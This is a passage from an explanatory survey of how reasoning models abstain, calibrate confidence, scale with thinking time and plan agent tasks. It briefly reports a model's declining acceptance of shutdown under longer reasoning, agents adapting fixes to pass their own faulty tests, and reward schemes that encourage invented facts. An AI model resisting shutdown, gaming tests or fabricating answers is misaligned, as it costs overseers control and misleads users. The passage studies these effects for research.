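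Qian and colleagues tested this on two reasoning models with 8 billion parameters. On unanswerable questions, one model's rate of declining to answer rose from 70.5% to 87.2%, and the other's rose by 21 percentage points. When the statement instead described repeatedly checking an answer without naming a concern, the system cut the two models' token use by 36% and 16% without lowering average accuracy. The observer only had to recognise behaviour visible in the text, not judge whether an answer was right.

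### Declining to answer and inventing facts

Training models to reason may make them worse at recognising that a question has no answer. In 2025 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta released AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets with questions that a model should decline to answer, such as those with missing information, false premises or no known answer. Models trained to reason declined 24% less often on average, and the rate fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had been trained on most.

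The rewards used in training help explain this. Under a scheme that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" earns the same as an error. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average and declining earns nothing. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that most benchmarks score models this way, and that this is one reason why models continue to invent facts, an error often called hallucination. They proposed stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with probability p of being right earns

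p − 3(1 − p)

on average. This is positive only if p is above 0.75. A model would then do best by answering when it is more than 75% sure and declining otherwise.

OpenAI's published results on SimpleQA, a test of short and difficult factual questions, show how much accuracy alone can hide:

| Model (2025) | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

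The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. These rates apply to questions chosen for their difficulty and would be much lower in ordinary use. Later models still make confident errors. Cacioli included six puzzles with misleading options. Of the 20 models, 17 got all six wrong, including several from 2026, and they kept every answer and bet that it was right.

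Training can also reward accurate confidence directly. Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT had a model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% earns 0.20 on average and stating 60% earns 0.36, the most possible. For an answer with probability p of being right, honest confidence earns p² on average, so the model also gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose failure is easier to predict. Damani and colleagues found that this training greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

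### A general sense of accuracy, or something simpler?

Training a model to predict its accuracy doesn't necessarily give it a general sense of when it is right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small models to predict their chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of training.

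However, on unfamiliar topics the trained confidence followed the consistency of a model's answers more closely than their accuracy. Yax and colleagues defined consistency as

consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities the model assigns to them, a measure of how spread out they are. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 and its chance of being right is 1%. For one model tested on unfamiliar medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high confidence to many answers that it consistently got wrong.

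In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency again. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, and otherwise relied on how settled their answer was. The models had to respond without a reasoning trace, so a reasoning model that could look for contradictions might do better.

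Confidence could also reflect a general sense of which questions are hard for language models. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 frontier models whether they could solve specific problems. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Once the researchers adjusted for overall ability, a model that said it could solve a problem was hardly more likely to succeed than one that said it couldn't. A model's confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted its own.

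Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting exclude such attempts as a workaround. An attempt may still give a user good evidence, because it can reveal difficulties that the question doesn't. The study's yes-or-no format also doesn't distinguish a model that is 60% sure from one that is 95% sure, so it could miss a weak form of self-knowledge.

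A stronger test would change what the model knows. Researchers could teach one copy of a model facts about an invented country and leave another copy unchanged. If confidence depends on a copy's own knowledge, it should rise only in the copy that learned the facts, and only on questions that copy now gets right. An estimate of question difficulty shared by both copies couldn't produce that difference.

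To separate accuracy from consistency, they could teach a third copy the same facts with errors that make some of them contradict each other. For example, the copy could learn that a country is landlocked and that its capital is on the coast. The copy would be confident in all its answers if it only tracks how settled they are, but it should be less confident where the facts conflict if it has a broader sense of its own accuracy. Even then, it could not be expected to doubt an error that fits everything else it has learned.

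## Does longer thinking give more reliable answers?

Models generally answer more accurately when they can reason for longer. But the gains shrink as reasoning traces get longer, and on some tasks extra reasoning makes the answers worse.

### Accuracy against effort

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a graph of the model's accuracy on AIME problems against the computation used to answer them. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), accuracy rises smoothly, but the scale for computation is logarithmic. Roughly,

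accuracy ≈ a + b × log(computation),

so each further gain of the same size costs more than the last. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds five percentage points, the next five points take another 2,000 tokens and the five after that another 4,000.

A developer can also use computation for more attempts instead of longer ones. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a trained scoring function raised it to 93%.

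In 2025, the developers of a model called s1 reproduced a rising curve after fine-tuning on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. They controlled the length of the trace by budget forcing, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes as follows:

1. If the trace reaches a chosen limit, the software ends it and the model has to answer.
2. If the model tries to stop before the researchers want it to, the software removes the end marker and adds "Wait", so the model continues.

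*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the rise in accuracy with longer reasoning came mainly, and perhaps entirely, from cutting traces short. A model that needs 4,000 tokens does badly if it has to answer after 1,000, so accuracy rises as the limit is relaxed. This doesn't show that the model benefits from reasoning for longer than it normally would. Adding "Wait" to extend the reasoning had inconsistent effects. For example, s1's score rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning with a fixed length limit, adding "Wait" made a model write more but did not restore the gains from longer reasoning.

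Current models let users choose an effort level instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The model generated 13.1 million tokens at the lowest level and 143.7 million at the highest. Digital Applied (2026) gives Anthropic's results for the earlier Fable 5 on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark. Natural20 gives Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

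| Model and test | Lowest effort reported | Extra-high effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Intelligence Index | 58 | 65 | 66 |
| Fable 5, FrontierCode (hardest part) | about 11.5% | 29.3% | 30.9% |
| Mythos 5, Mathematical Olympiad | 99.8% | 99.8% | not reported |

In the first two rows, most of the gain comes before the last increase in effort. Going from extra-high to maximum effort raised Fable 5.1's score by one point and its average cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. Mythos 5 had almost no room left to improve. Extra effort can also fail to help because a problem is too hard. GPT-5.5 scored about 5% to 6% on the same part of FrontierCode at every effort level.

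The gains from longer thinking can be large on professional work such as writing reports. Artificial Analysis found a gap of 407 Elo points between effort levels of Claude Opus 5 on such tasks, with the higher level using about eight times as many tokens. Under the standard Elo formula, the higher level would win about 91% of direct comparisons.

The highest effort setting does not always give the best results. According to MindStudio, Opus 5 did best on FrontierCode at medium effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high rather than maximum effort. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, argues that no single score can objectively describe a model whose results depend on how much it may write.

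### Why long traces look worse than they are

Studies that simply compare long traces with short ones often find that the long ones contain more errors. But models tend to write more on hard problems, and they also make more mistakes on them. Long traces can therefore look worse even where longer reasoning helps, as these invented numbers show:

| Problems | Right with a short trace | Right with a long trace |
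|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 6 of 20 (30%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 78 of 100 (78%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |

Long traces do better than short ones on both easy and hard problems. They do worse overall because 80 of the 100 long traces come from hard problems, compared with 20 of the short ones.

Researchers can avoid this by setting the length themselves, so that the same problems get both short and long traces. However, a model that is forced to continue may behave differently from one that continues because it has more to work out. An effort setting is less forceful but also controls length less precisely. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the model appeared to skip reasoning at both low and medium effort.

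Another method is to have the model answer the same problem several times and compare its shorter attempts with its longer ones, which keeps the problem's difficulty constant. But trouble early in an attempt may cause both the extra length and the wrong answer. Only changing the length directly can rule this out.

### Tasks where more reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, measured the effect of reasoning length in two ways. First, they asked models for different amounts of reasoning, from none to many thousands of tokens. Second, they collected five answers to each question without mentioning length, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy at each rank. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, so they designed or selected tasks where it might.

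| Task | What the model had to do | What went wrong in longer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with distractions | Count two objects mentioned before irrelevant probabilities or computer code | The model kept returning to the irrelevant details |
| Imitation paradoxes | Answer a trivial question worded like a famous puzzle | The model applied the solution to the famous puzzle |
| Predicting grades | Estimate a student's grade from habits such as study and sleep | The model gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress |
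| Logic grids | Work out from clues who has which job, house and so on | The model tried too many possibilities and doubted sound deductions |

In the counting task, a prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add some unrelated statistics as distractions, and then ask for the number of fruits, which was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractions, R1's accuracy was about 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. That drop did not appear when the researchers set R1's reasoning budget. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable, though o3 also wrote less.

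One puzzle imitates the birthday paradox by describing a room in which two people probably share a birthday, but it asks only how many rooms there are. Models treated it as the original problem and began calculating probabilities. Adding irrelevant material improved o3's accuracy here, apparently because it made the resemblance less obvious.

Hours of study were the best predictor of students' grades, with a correlation of 0.73, but Opus 4 relied on them less as it reasoned longer. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely fixed the problem, so the extra reasoning did harm mainly when the model had no data to test its theories against.

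On logic grids, longer attempts were less accurate for nearly every model when the models chose their own length. But when the researchers asked for more reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and o3-mini became more accurate overall, although Opus 4 got worse before it improved again. Gema and colleagues conclude that models allocate their reasoning badly when they choose its length themselves. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that a wrong deduction leads to contradictions, and the model then writes a lot while trying to resolve them.

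The counting results are harder to explain this way, because Opus 4 also got worse when the researchers asked it to reason more. These were 2025 models and the questions were designed to mislead, so we can't infer much about ordinary use from the size of the effect. But real prompts often contain irrelevant material, such as search results that only loosely match the question.

Longer reasoning can also change the attitudes a model expresses. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of its answers when it reasoned little and 47% when it reasoned much longer. o3's acceptance rose from 72% to 76%. Most other safety questions showed no clear trend.

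*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that R1's accuracy improves with longer reasoning up to a point and then falls, and that this point differs between problems. No fixed limit on reasoning length would therefore suit every problem. R1 also tended to return to ways of framing the problem that it had already tried instead of looking for new ones. Kang and colleagues measured a similar behavior, rechecking after a first answer, and found that it used many tokens and corrected few errors.

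### The Apple puzzle study

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) argued that reasoning models have a more basic limit. They used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers along a line, taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

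The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart. Models had up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move. The results fell into three ranges:

- On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better, and used fewer tokens.
- On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better.
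- On hard puzzles, both kinds of model failed completely, though the reasoning models could handle somewhat larger puzzles first.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although most were far below the token limit. This drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as signs of a fundamental limit on how far reasoning can scale.

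*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that its human author says Claude Opus mostly wrote, objected to the scoring. Some large puzzles have solutions longer than the output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution, because a three-person boat cannot carry six or more pairs across under the rules, so a model could only fail them. The reply also pointed out that models could write a short program that prints the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which shows they knew the method.

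A rough calculation helps assess the first objection. Suppose a move takes ten tokens to write and a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost none |

The output limit rules out a full list of moves for 15 disks, but the models began to fail at about eight, where the list would easily fit. The last column suggests another reason for the collapse. Even a very small error rate per move makes a long list almost certain to contain a mistake, so accuracy can fall sharply as disks are added even if the error rate stays the same. This would also explain why having the algorithm didn't help, since the models still had to carry it out reliably.

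Still, a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. With 10 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with 12 it went wrong before move 50. It also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves, so the objection about impossible puzzles doesn't apply. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few such puzzles in training. They also acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning.

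Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a language-model system solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave the model the strategy, made a separate request for each move, and used voting to catch errors. Language models can therefore get past the point of collapse with suitable software around them, but this result doesn't show how far a model can get in one long trace.

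Whatever limit the Apple team found in the models of early 2025 did not prevent later reasoning models from doing mathematics far harder than these puzzles. Opus 5 scored a perfect 42 points on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools, according to MindStudio. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier of a benchmark on which Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for a proof checker, and that they also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

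### Do errors become more random?

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One might give the same wrong answer every time, while the other gives different answers on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these using a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. The share of error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence:

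error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

If a right answer to a yes-or-no question scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a model that is right with probability p has an average squared error of 1 − p. This error is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Suppose two models are each right half the time on a set of ten questions.

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
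|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on five questions, always wrong on five | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Right half the time on every question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |

Asking again exposes the second model's errors but not the first's.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, programming and safety, collecting at least 30 answers per question in most tests. They mainly used a version of the formula for probabilities, and other versions gave similar results. On questions where models reasoned longer on average, a larger share of the error was random. This comparison doesn't separate length from difficulty, so they also split the answers to each science question at the median length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were substantially more random. They found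 a similar result on programming tasks when they compared runs with more and fewer actions.

When the researchers instead gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so the earlier finding doesn't show that writing more makes a model erratic. As with the logic grids, long traces look worse when they arise naturally than when researchers ask for them. This is probably because a model writes more when it hasn't settled on an approach, and its answer then depends more on chance. By contrast, *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) forced models to continue by repeatedly adding "Wait", and Hägele and colleagues cite it as evidence that this artificial overthinking makes answers vary more.

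As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less random on easy questions but tended to become more random on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model improves. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance from 0.20 to 0.15, total error halves but error-incoherence rises from 40% to 60%.

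Random errors are also easier to reduce than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is less useful once a model acts in the world, since it usually can't undo an action and try again. They expect advanced models to fail on hard tasks more through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal, though they note that a badly chosen training objective could still produce consistent errors.

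### What a user can infer from a long trace

An unusually long trace is mainly a sign that the problem was hard for the model. In the invented example above, someone who knows only that a trace is long should lower their estimate of the chance that the answer is right from about 69%, the average over all 200 attempts, to 59%. But asking for less reasoning would be a mistake, because shorter traces did worse on both kinds of problem.

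Whether a reasoning trace counts as long depends on the model and the kind of task, since a stronger model may need to write much less. A short trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model can be quickly and consistently wrong.

A user can check an answer with a very long trace by asking the same question again in new conversations. If the answers differ, the user should not rely on any single one, but agreement doesn't rule out a consistent error. Removing irrelevant material from the question may also help, since such material misled models in the counting tasks.

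The right effort level depends on the task. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes advice from Anthropic's developer team to use high effort by default for Fable 5 and extra-high only for the hardest problems. A developer with many similar tasks can do better by testing a sample with known answers at several levels and choosing the lowest level beyond which accuracy stops improving.

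## Does planning before acting improve what a model does?

A reasoning model can use extra effort to work out its next step or to plan the whole task. A plan is a written sequence of subgoals for later steps to follow. Planning sentences strongly influenced the answer in the mathematics problems that Bogdan and colleagues studied. Planning is harder for an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, because files, programs and websites may differ from what its plan assumed.

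### Three ways to organise a repair

Suppose a shop's sales page crashes on days without sales. One line divides by the number of sales, and a chart further down also fails if there are none. The second error appears only after the agent has repaired the first. Here is how three procedures might go:

| Stage | Plan fully, then act | Reason before each action | Replan after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
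| Start | List four steps: find the fault, write a test for a day without sales, repair the fault, run the test | Decide to look for the fault | List the same four steps |
| The agent finds the division | Write the test, then repair the division | Repair the division at once | Write the test, then repair the division |
| The page still crashes | Stop, because no steps are left | Read the new error and repair the chart | Write new steps: repair the chart, run the test again |
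| Result | The page is still broken | The page works but has no test | The page works and has a test |

An agent that reasons before each action may also think of writing a test, but it has no list to check. Replanning looks best here because the first plan was nearly right. If that plan had pointed to the wrong file, the agent might have wasted many steps before anything failed.

The first two procedures come from early prompting methods. Plan-and-Solve (2023) replaced the instruction to think step by step with instructions to divide the problem into parts and then solve them. *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) reports that Plan-and-Solve scored 76.7% on arithmetic tasks. ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a model write some reasoning, take an action, read the result and repeat.

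Researchers disagree about whether ReAct counts as planning. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) describes it as planning before every action, while *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the no-plan condition. So when a study reports that planning helps, its baseline may be a model that doesn't reason at all or one that reasons one step at a time, as in ReAct.

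### Agents with and without a written plan

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, kept the model and its software the same and changed only the plan. They used SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, with tests that check whether a change works. In one condition, the model received only the issue description. In another, it first wrote a plan of at most eight steps without changing any code, then received that plan with an instruction to follow it. In a third, a stronger model wrote the plan.

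The quality of the plan mattered. The researchers report that the gains from changing the plan were larger than the losses from running models in coding software they had not been trained to use. In a preliminary test, two models that wrote their own plans gained only 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points, or about ten issues out of 500, though the gain appeared in both programs used to run them.

Every condition allowed up to 100 turns for the repair, not counting the planning phase, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. A stronger model's plan may also contain the diagnosis, so the weaker model may benefit from being told what is wrong as well as from having a list of steps. Giving the agent an equally long plan for a different issue would help separate the effect of the plan's content from the effect of the extra text.

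Developers can also write one general plan for every task. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied such a plan in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work on code. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, repair the code, and validate the repair. The researchers collected 21,120 runs in which four models worked with this plan, no plan, or one of six variations.

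Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, and both mostly kept to a similar order of work without instructions. The drop was larger for DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which often went straight from reading the code to changing it when they had no plan.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. When they removed only the instruction to reproduce the fault, every model succeeded less often. R1's success rate fell especially far, but in 349 runs it had written tool requests in a format that the software could not read, so its result is weak evidence about the value of the missing step. Adding steps could also hurt performance. When told to run the project's existing tests first, DeepSeek-V3 was often sidetracked by setting up the test environment and by irrelevant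 results.

Even a sensible plan can cause a model to fail. Without the standard plan, each model resolved between 11 and 34 issues that it had failed to resolve with the plan. Some of these differences were due to chance, but the researchers also found a pattern in the runs. The plan required a test that reproduced the bug, and the model wrote an incorrect test, then kept changing its fix to pass it. Without that instruction, the model skipped the test and wrote the correct fix. The researchers suspect that the model may have seen some of these fixes in training.

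Detailed instructions can also make a small model less accurate. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) required two 8-billion-parameter models to plan, monitor and evaluate their work in separate phases. On school mathematics, Llama-3's accuracy fell from 80.7% with an ordinary prompt to 69.6%. Qwen3, which already had a reasoning mode, stayed at about 91.7%. Because the prompt imposed all three phases together, the experiment can't show how much of Llama-3's drop came from planning.

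### How often to stop and think

A plan made at the start can't account for what the agent discovers later. In March 2025 Anthropic tested a "think" tool that let Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out its reasoning in the middle of a task. The tool fetched no information and changed nothing. It was meant to let the model consider a new result before acting, for example by checking whether a customer's ticket met the conditions for a refund.

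The main test was τ-bench, in which a model helps simulated customers while following a company's rules. On retail tasks, adding the tool raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. On airline tasks, which had more complicated rules, it rose from 37.0% to 57.0%, but only when the prompt also included examples of how to reason about customers' requests. Without the examples, the tool did much worse, about as well as reasoning before the response. Anthropic did not report testing the examples without the tool, so the examples may account for much of the gain. On software issues, the tool improved performance by 1.6% on average.

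In December 2025, Anthropic added a note advising developers to use the model's own reasoning mode instead of a separate tool in most cases, saying that this mode has improved and offers similar benefits. Newer models can also reason between tool calls, which reduces the need for the tool.

Paglieri and colleagues tested how often an agent should make a new plan. They used Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, and a search through a network that the agent could see only part of. Llama-3.3-70B planned at every step, at fixed intervals of two, four, eight or more steps, or never. Across 100 runs in each setting, it did best at intermediate intervals in both environments. In the network, it backtracked most when it planned at every step, apparently because each new plan could reverse the last one.

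The researchers describe the choice as a comparison of benefit and cost. An agent should make a new plan if

expected reward with the new plan − expected reward with the old plan > cost of planning,

where the cost includes tokens, delay and the instability that comes from changing plans. The agent doesn't calculate these quantities. Telling a model to plan "only when necessary" did not work reliably either, as models tended to plan always or never.

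Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose when to plan. They first showed it 1,024 recorded games, with plans at some steps, and then used reinforcement learning. It did better than a model trained on the same actions with the plans removed. But after reinforcement learning without the recorded games, the model that could plan did worse than the one that only acted. As in the Countdown experiments, examples of a useful habit had to come before the rewards. The trained model slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 0.387 to 0.379, and wrote 85% fewer tokens.

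### Agents that reason instead of looking

An agent may keep reasoning about what a file contains when it could open the file. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, looked for this in nearly 4,000 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. A language model scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10 without being shown whether the repair had worked. It gave high scores to agents that kept planning without acting, issued several commands that depended on one another without waiting for the results, or ended the task based on an untested prediction.

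Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average and ordinary models 2.2. Models with higher scores resolved fewer issues, but this is only a correlation. A weak model may get stuck because it doesn't understand the code, and show all these behaviours as a result.

The score helped identify better attempts. OpenAI's o1 resolved 21.0% of the issues at low effort. When the researchers ran it twice on each issue and kept the attempt with the lower score, the rate rose to 27.3%. Choosing between the attempts at random would have left it at about 21%. High effort resolved 29.1% but cost $1,400, compared with $800 for the two low-effort attempts.

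Overthinking in this sense isn't the same as reasoning for longer. o1's average overthinking score was lower at high effort (2.4) than at low effort (2.8). The format a model uses to send commands also matters. When o1 could use its built-in format for tool requests, its score fell to 1.05 and it resolved 47.7% of the issues. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format alone explains such a large improvement, but an awkward command format may account for some of the apparent preference for thinking over acting.

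### Do agents follow their plans?

Oota and colleagues had three models write a plan and then gave it to an ordinary ReAct agent running on the same model. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step it could score, in the stated order. Other actions could come in between. These are the results for Qwen3.6-35B:

| Tasks | All plans followed | Shortest plans | Plans of more than ten steps |
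|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household (ALFWorld) | 23.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 36.1% | 62.4% | 4.2% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 42.2% | 65.9% | 5.4% |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 23.5% | 47.9% | 3.6% |

On software issues, the three models followed between 12% and 25% of their plans in full. A single missed step counts as a failure, so they may have followed parts of the others. An agent that follows each step of a five-step plan with probability 0.75 will follow the whole plan 24% of the time.

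In another condition, software enforced the structure of the plan. For example, it could pass each subgoal to a separate worker, or try several plans and have a judge choose the best result. Success rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software issues. Enforcement may not explain all of this gain, because trying several plans worked best on the household tasks, and an agent that can try more than once has an advantage however closely it follows each plan. The models were also poor at choosing a procedure. On every benchmark, every model did better using the best single procedure for all tasks than when it made its own choices.

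Liu and colleagues used a less strict measure with three parts: the share of planned phases that occur, the share that first occur in the right order, and a penalty for phases that were not in the plan. The overall score is

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

An agent that reads the code, repairs it and stops has covered two of the four phases in the standard plan. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its compliance is about 0.63. If it carries out all four phases but writes the test before reading the code, its coverage and fidelity are 1 and its order is 0.75, so its compliance is about 0.91.

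Successful runs of Devstral-small and R1 followed the plan significantly more closely than failed runs. GPT-5 mini showed a slight tendency in the other direction, probably because on easy issues it often skipped the test that reproduces the fault, while on hard ones it followed the plan more closely. Simply comparing successful and failed runs can therefore make a useful plan look harmful.

The experiment that repeated the plan gives better evidence that a plan can guide action, because the researchers controlled when it appeared. When they repeated it after every five steps, success improved across the four models, but compliance rose clearly only for DeepSeek-V3. They think reminders stop an agent from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders, as error messages and file contents accumulate after the original instructions.

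### When a person approves the plan

Many coding tools have a plan mode, in which the agent examines a project and proposes changes for a developer to approve. In *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), 16 developers each reviewed plans for two new features in a bookmark manager. They used the usual plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex for one plan, and a system called Waypoint for the other. Waypoint let them comment on individual assumptions and add tests that the work had to pass. Agents then carried out all 32 approved plans without further help, and another 16 runs had no plan.

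All 48 programs passed every test of the requested features. Neither planning nor approval could improve on that score, so the tests can't show whether either would help with harder work. The tests also missed some failures. One program passed even though the agent had stopped after the server code and hadn't made the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

Approval did change what the agents built. One developer asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with the remaining time shown, and the agent added both. Agents fulfilled 42 of the 51 such requests that the researchers traced from the approved plans into the finished programs. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 in the usual plan mode, where most of the failures involved tests or final checks that the agent never ran. The requests differed between the two systems, so the comparison is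 less exact.

A person's approval is not strong evidence that a plan is sound. Seven of the 32 review sessions contained no question, correction or comment, and five of ten practitioners in earlier interviews had accepted plans they did not fully understand. With Waypoint, developers were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a short quiz about the project and the plan. They also spent 18 minutes on review and revision, compared with 8 in the usual mode.

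### Plans that a model never writes

A model can also plan without writing anything down. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that internal activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" was already present at the end of the first line.

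They then changed this activity to test whether it affected the line. When they suppressed the part associated with "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity associated with "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to that word. The model had therefore chosen a likely ending in advance and used it to compose the line. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone could give. However, the plan covered only one line of verse, and a long software task may need more planning than a model can do this way.

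The experiments with agents offer less direct evidence. Paglieri and colleagues found that a larger penalty on planning tokens made their trained agent write fewer plans without greatly reducing its score. They suggest that the agent had learned to plan internally, but it may instead have learned good responses to familiar situations. The same two explanations could account for GPT-5 mini's orderly work without instructions. An agent may therefore be planning even when it doesn't write a plan.

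### Formal tests of planning

Some tests measure only whether a model can produce a valid plan. A typical problem in PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the positions of some blocks, and the model must produce a sequence of moves that puts them into specified stacks. A program checks that every move is legal and that the last one reaches the goal.

GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems in 2023, and almost none when the researchers replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues gave GPT-5 harder problems from a planning competition. It solved about as many as LAMA, an established planning program, though disguising the words still lowered its score. The early PlanBench results are therefore out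 of date for the best models.

The rules and starting position in these problems are complete and correct, so a valid plan is certain to work. In the sales-page example, the agent was missing the fact that the chart was also faulty, and greater skill at arranging known moves would not have uncovered it.

### A hundred steps in a row

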